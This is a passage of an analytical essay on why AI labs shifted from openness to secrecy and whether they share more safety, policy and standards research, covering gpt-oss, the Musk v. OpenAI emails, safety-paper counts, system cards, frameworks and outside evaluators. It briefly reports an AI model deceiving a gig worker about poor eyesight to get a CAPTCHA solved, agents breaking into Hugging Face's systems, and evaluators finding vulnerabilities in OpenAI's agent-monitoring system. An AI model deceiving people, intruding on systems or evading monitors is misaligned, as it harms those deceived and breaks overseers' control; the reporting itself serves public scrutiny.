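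Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave an equally commercial explanation that month. He wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company's business was not selling access to AI models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. By then Meta was also spending heavily on a new AI division, so it had a larger investment to protect. Either safety or commerce could explain why its April 2026 model was closed.

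The comparison covers few companies, and someone else might judge their level of worry differently. The open models also tended to be less capable than the best closed ones, as Björkegren found, so releasing them was less dangerous. A company that is behind has more to gain by attracting users with free models. The clearest pattern is on the left side of the table, where companies that sell their best models closed them whether or not they warned of catastrophe.

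### What made labs open up again

OpenAI returned to open weights on 5 August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss. The larger has about 117 billion parameters. OpenAI described its architecture and the computing used to train it, but gave only a general description of the training data. Two days later it launched GPT-5, its new flagship, and kept that model's weights and method secret.

Competition seems to have prompted OpenAI's shift toward open models. Altman announced plans for an open model about two months after DeepSeek's R1 unsettled the industry. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, he said he wanted the world to build on American technology that reflected democratic values. This was partly a political argument, but also an argument for using OpenAI's models over those of its Chinese competitors.

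Safety affected the timing of the release. In July 2025 Altman postponed it for further tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI's researchers then trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and computer attacks. They concluded that it still fell short of the level OpenAI defines as high risk, and OpenAI went ahead. The delay lasted only a few weeks, but safety concerns probably caused it, since OpenAI lost time against DeepSeek and Meta by waiting.

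A lab that withheld a method because it was dangerous would have less reason to keep withholding it once others could build equally capable models. OpenAI followed this pattern with GPT-2. But when it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, it still had not published the model's size or training method, although several competitors had long since matched it. Some of the methods may still have been useful for newer models, but that is a weaker reason to hide the number of parameters, from which competitors would have learned very little by then.

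Musk's company xAI published the weights of its first Grok model in March 2024, shortly after he sued OpenAI, but kept its newer ones private at the time. An older model has usually lost most of its commercial value, and publicly available alternatives have made it less dangerous to release, so we can't tell from cases like this one whether the motive is commerce or safety.

### What Musk v. OpenAI revealed

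Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose might have established why the company stopped sharing its research, but no court decided whether his accusations were true. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and on 18 May the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted this finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

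Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also made clear she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI, so the witnesses had little occasion to explain how fear of their own models had affected their decisions. Much of the testimony described in Associated Press' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* concerned the cost of computing. Sutskever told the jury that progress in AI required a big computer because the brain is one. How far profit motivated OpenAI to become a commercial company is still disputed.

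The emails are more useful, though each side had reasons to publicise some and not others. OpenAI (2024) released a collection of them that December in response to Musk's claims. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI could not yet build AI because it lacked "key ideas", which came from top people. In July 2017 he wrote that fast enough hardware had been the missing ingredient all along, and that researchers with enough of it would find the right algorithms. He wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

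This change of mind altered the case for openness. When ideas are scarce, a lab needs brilliant researchers, and publishing helps attract them, but when hardware is scarce, it needs money. Scarce hardware also changes the danger of publishing, because a careless builder with a small budget can do little with a published idea, while Google can use it at once. By the summer of 2017, OpenAI therefore had less reason to fear Scott Alexander's Dr. Amoral, unless he had a large budget, and more reason to fear Google, its largest competitor.

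That same July, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman fully agreed, and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and, at some unspecified date, a government project. Neither man mentioned publishing, and Musk offered his worry about security as an additional reason for a change they were already considering because of money.

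In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, made a competitive argument against publishing in an email to Musk. He wrote that OpenAI could not match Google's resources, and warned that doing its research in the open might be helping Google for free, because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to OpenAI's leaders and said he agreed. About two months later OpenAI published its Charter, which gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. OpenAI's leaders had read Karpathy's argument by then, but that doesn't prove it influenced the Charter.

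Karen Hao's reporting suggests that this pressure continued. For *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, published in MIT Technology Review in February 2020, she spent three days at the company's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews. She concluded that fierce competitiveness and a growing need for money had eroded OpenAI's commitment to transparency and openness. Many interviewees insisted on anonymity, so readers cannot easily check their accounts. The article is still valuable because it describes commercial pressure on OpenAI before the company had a product or commercial revenue.

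### The best case for safety

Defenders of the safety explanation can accept nearly all of this evidence. If the main danger is a close race, keeping methods from rivals is a safety measure, and the concern is no less real because secrecy also makes money. A company may sincerely believe that it must lead to build AI carefully, and that it needs revenue to lead. On this view, competition is itself the danger, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused the secrecy.

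The early record suggests that this view was sincere, because Altman, Sutskever and Anthropic were not defending an established source of income. Altman proposed his bylaw on dangerous technology before OpenAI's launch, and Sutskever wrote his email about six weeks after that proposal. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to sell it that year.

But OpenAI also did things that sped up the race. The launch of ChatGPT led Google's executives to declare an emergency. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. A month later, OpenAI declined to explain how it had built GPT-4. Keeping methods secret while launching products quickly makes more sense for a company trying to win a race than for one trying to slow it down.

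Secrecy also protected OpenAI's lead for only a limited time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in a popular public ranking in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release. Competitors might have caught up sooner if OpenAI had published its methods, but nobody knows how many months sooner.

Critics go further and say that labs use safety as a cover for trade secrecy. OpenAI's behaviour in 2023 does not fit this suspicion well, since its chief scientist openly ranked competition above safety as a reason for secrecy. People can also sincerely persuade themselves that what benefits their company is good for the world. A stated concern is most convincing when the company gives something up to act on it. Anthropic gave up sales by holding Claude back, and OpenAI lost time by delaying gpt-oss, but OpenAI gave up very little by withholding the details of GPT-4.

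### Which decisions have a clear cause

For each of the main decisions, the table asks whether the lab would have published the work had it been harmless.

| Decision | More likely cause | Main reason for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays the full GPT-2, 2019 | Danger | It was not selling the model and released it once it judged the risk small |
| OpenAI keeps GPT-3's weights, 2020 | Cannot be separated | It cited both income and misuse, and soon gave Microsoft an exclusive licence |
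| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | Danger | The delay cost it sales |
| Google puts products before papers, 2023 | Commerce | Its head of AI reportedly gave competition as the reason |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-4's method, 2023 | Commerce was probably enough | Sutskever ranked competition first, and the method stayed secret after rivals caught up |
| Anthropic withholds capabilities research, since 2023 | Cannot be separated | The same rule protects its income and avoids helping competitors in a race |
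| OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, 2024 | Commerce was probably enough | Competitors could have trained their models on it |
| DeepMind blocks unfavourable comparisons, reported 2025 | Commerce | The papers contained no dangerous information |
| Companies withhold cryptographic findings, 2026 | Danger | They published comparable results that they considered harmless |

Concern about danger was the more likely cause when a lab delayed a particular model or withheld a particular finding. Commerce better explains the general rules about methods and papers, which account for most of what the large labs stopped sharing. The most important exception is Anthropic's rule, because its founders had warned about races before the company had much revenue and might have kept the same rule without any revenue. Outsiders could better judge its motive if Anthropic published an old method that no longer gave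 it an advantage, or explained why publishing even that would be dangerous.

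## Has the sharing of safety, policy and standards research grown?

In its Charter, OpenAI also expected that sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" would become more important as concern about danger grew. The labs now publish much more about the safety of their models than they did in 2018. The evidence on policy research is mixed, and the labs have shared some of the most important work on standards with governments and other companies but not with the public.

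### Safety papers from the labs

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and also searched arXiv for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They found 80 papers, fewer than three a month, and put each in the category that fit it best.

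| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar situations or under attack | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designing systems to be safe from the start | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
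| Building misbehaving models in order to study them | 1 |
| Dangers from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 |
| Controlling a model that may be working against its developer | 0 |

Commercial value probably explains part of this pattern. Training on human feedback also makes a chatbot easier to sell, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods they could use soon. Interpretability has less direct commercial value. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on it, and Delaney and colleagues thought the company's values and history might explain this.

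Their count starts almost four years after the Charter, so it cannot show growth since 2018, but conference papers cover a longer period. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, nine of the 2,701 papers accepted in 2019 were about AI safety, compared with 744 of 12,249 in 2025. Researchers from Google DeepMind appear on at least 107 of the safety papers accepted since 2019, those from OpenAI on 74 and those from Anthropic on 51. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so these figures are approximate. Most of the growth came from people outside the labs and the established safety organisations.

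Strauss and colleagues used a broader definition of safety that included reliability and policy. They counted as safety research about 18% of the generative AI papers with an author from one of five companies, and 13% of those with an author from one of six universities. But only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The companies had published about six papers on how models influence people's behaviour, and none on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots, though a keyword search may have missed some. Still, the companies hold the records that would show such harm, and could face lawsuits if they published evidence of it.

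The share of a lab's publications that concern safety is an especially misleading measure. Finke, in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, sorted posts and papers by title and found that the share had risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic up to 2025. If a lab publishes $S$ items on safety and $O$ on everything else, the share is

$$\frac{S}{S+O}.$$

If a lab that publishes 20 items on safety and 80 on other subjects starts withholding 60 of the others, its safety share rises from 20% to 50% even though it publishes nothing more about safety. Readers of Finke's post objected similarly that the labs withhold most of their work on making language models more capable. They also noticed that the count had missed a separate Anthropic website containing many of the company's safety posts, which may explain some of Anthropic's apparent decline.

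Labs sometimes have good reasons to withhold safety research too. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on how a model resists attacks may help attackers. The Charter did not say what a lab should do in such cases.

### System cards, frameworks and risk reports

Besides papers, AI labs now publish system cards that describe the dangers of new models. None did so in 2018. The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 described how outside testers had examined whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources. The testers concluded that these versions could not do so effectively. In one exercise, however, the model persuaded a worker on an online job site to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI disclosed this worrying ability on the same day that it declined to reveal the model's size.

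Companies have also begun to publish safety frameworks, in which they state which dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards they will add if they find them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had one, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Outsiders know when OpenAI and Anthropic began to treat their models as seriously dangerous because both companies announced these decisions under their frameworks.

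The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with fuller frameworks but criticises their "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. A company can therefore publish a longer framework every year without restricting what it does.

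Anthropic went further with its February 2026 Risk Report by letting outsiders check part of the argument against unpublished evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section on catastrophic risks from a model that automates AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's reviewers read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR published its original and updated reviews, so readers can see how its assessment changed.

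In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users tried to misuse them, and that OpenAI found Claude 4 models did less well when testers tried to get around their built-in safeguards. The two competitors had agreed to publish these findings, whereas DeepMind's managers had reportedly blocked a paper on a rival's weaknesses to avoid seeming hostile. It probably helped that both had just released newer models, which the tests did not cover.

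### Policy research at OpenAI

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025. The table gives the results for three of those years.

| Word and its variants | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | 24 | 687 |
| Risk | 11 | 12 | 386 |
| Policy | 83 | 11 | 122 |
| Governance | 0 | 0 | 18 |
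| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 7 |

"Policy" was most frequent in 2017, with 143 mentions, but most of the early mentions probably had nothing to do with governments. OpenAI worked mainly on reinforcement learning in those years, and in that field a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its next action. In July 2017 OpenAI released a popular method called Proximal Policy Optimization. The 2017 peak is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI wrote more about public policy before the Charter than after it.

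Mentions of "safe" and "risk" grew too much to be an accident, though OpenAI also published more articles over the years. Some of the mentions come from product announcements, so the counts measure what the company talked about, not how much research it shared. Wilfley and colleagues separately reviewed 180 OpenAI publications, 31 of which used "ethics" or a variant, compared with 16 of the 424 web articles.

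Two former employees have said that OpenAI made policy research harder to publish. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research there, left in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he considered important. He accepted that a company needed some restrictions.

In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company that September, had warned colleagues in a parting message that their team was drifting from research towards advocacy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo that the company should talk about hard subjects but was also responsible for building solutions. A spokesman said OpenAI had expanded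 its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

Both accounts could be true, since a larger team can publish more papers while managers block the most uncomfortable ones. OpenAI has published some uncomfortable findings, including a 2023 estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80% of American workers. A similar forecast would be more awkward now, because OpenAI has more customers and more influence over how governments regulate it. But nobody outside the company has seen the work it allegedly held back.

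### Standards, often behind closed doors

The labs have helped write standards mainly through joint bodies. In February 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic joined a US government consortium that was drafting guidelines for testing AI and managing its risks. That August both agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Government testers may learn a great deal from this access, but the public sees only what the institute or the companies decide to publish.

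Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. It has published reports on subjects such as safety frameworks and tests for biological risks. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This may be the kind of sharing the Charter meant, but only member companies receive the information, which is sensible for vulnerabilities that haven't been fixed yet.

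The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) also lists researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among many others. This shows that the labs took part in this international effort, but not how much any of them contributed.

The Model Context Protocol, perhaps the most widely used standard from a frontier lab, has little to do with safety. Anthropic published it in November 2024 to connect AI models with other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. All three companies can sell more useful products if their models work with the same tools. They have less to gain from a safety standard that might delay a product, unless their competitors adopt it too.

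### When danger is a reason to publish

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI began to argue that the public needed to know more about its internal progress because its models were becoming dangerous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how its researchers use AI agents to write code and run experiments. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 standard workdays for every day worked by a person. OpenAI also included less flattering figures, for example that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

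The most useful figures for policymakers concern what happened when OpenAI restricted work on its model GPT-6 Astra in August. In the following week, the computing it allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Restricting one dangerous model had mostly moved the computing elsewhere. The figures also allow a calculation that OpenAI did not print. If $A$ is the computing that Astra-class models used before that week and $B$ the amount that other models used, then

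$$0.172B\approx0.85\times0.592A,$$

so $B$ was about 2.9 times $A$. Astra-class models had therefore been using roughly a quarter of the computing in this part of OpenAI's training. A competitor could do the same sum, which is why even a report about safety can have a commercial cost.

OpenAI said it hoped to encourage "a norm of public disclosure" and that the law should require companies to track such progress publicly. It also said it would keep protecting proprietary information. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a separate post, calling for the industry to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

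Pachocki supported this proposal in November by releasing figures that labs usually keep secret. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the scores of the company's models on a simple test of prediction. A model reads a text and assigns a probability $p_i$ to each of its $N$ tokens before seeing it. Its log-perplexity is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i,$$

and a lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that solved long-standing mathematical problems about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be about 50%, but did not know what they would be.

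He proposed that developers agree on a limit and stay within it until they can understand and monitor their models better. Such an agreement would need a common measure, and companies are unlikely to hold back unless they can see whether their rivals are doing the same. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures mattered more.

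A lab that reasons like this adds a benefit to the earlier calculation about whether to publish. Let $V$ be the value it places on making an agreement more likely. It now publishes if

$$B+V>sR,$$

where $B$ is the benefit in recruitment and reputation and $sR$ the revenue it loses to competitors. In the earlier example, publication was worth $5 million and cost $100 million, so $V$ would have to exceed $95 million. The cost is probably much lower for a perplexity score than for a training method, because a rival learns how well OpenAI is doing but not how to do it. OpenAI may also have gained by advertising its progress and by proposing a measure that it already used.

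Other people cannot repeat the measurement because OpenAI tested the models on its own private code. Even on a public text, scores from different companies would be hard to compare, because companies can divide text into tokens differently. If one company's method produces 20% fewer tokens than another's, and both models predict the whole text equally well, the first company's average score per token will be 25% higher, such as 1.00 instead of 0.80.

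The measure also leaves out some of the most important recent progress. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. In between, OpenAI introduced reasoning models such as o1, and Pachocki agreed that reasoning does not lower perplexity. A limit based only on perplexity would therefore not have restrained those models. Pachocki wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements, but he did not propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

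Despite these weaknesses, the essay is good evidence that concern about danger can lead a lab to publish more about its capabilities, a possibility the Charter did not mention. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that labs usually treat figures like those in the essay as trade secrets.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Companies are less comfortable letting outsiders decide what to publish about their AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence a few days later. But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies were still seeking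 strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that reports, or evaluators who later worked with rivals, might give away trade secrets.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it removed only confidential information. The difference between approving a report and removing confidential information from it matters less if the company decides what is confidential, because the facts that would help a competitor may also be the ones a reader needs to judge a model's risks.

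An investigation that summer had shown how hard it is to be independent of a company that controls access. After agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined the incident. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. OpenAI removed nonpublic information from their report. The two groups also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They admitted they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents.

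More than 200 researchers signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their findings and be protected from retaliation. Retaliation soon became an issue at OpenAI, which dismissed three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

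Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or the models' design. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

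OpenAI also let outsiders publish unwelcome results that month. One employee of METR and one of Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. Other developers can use such a report to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. That caution may well be justified for biological details, but readers of an approved review cannot tell whether Anthropic would have approved a more critical one.
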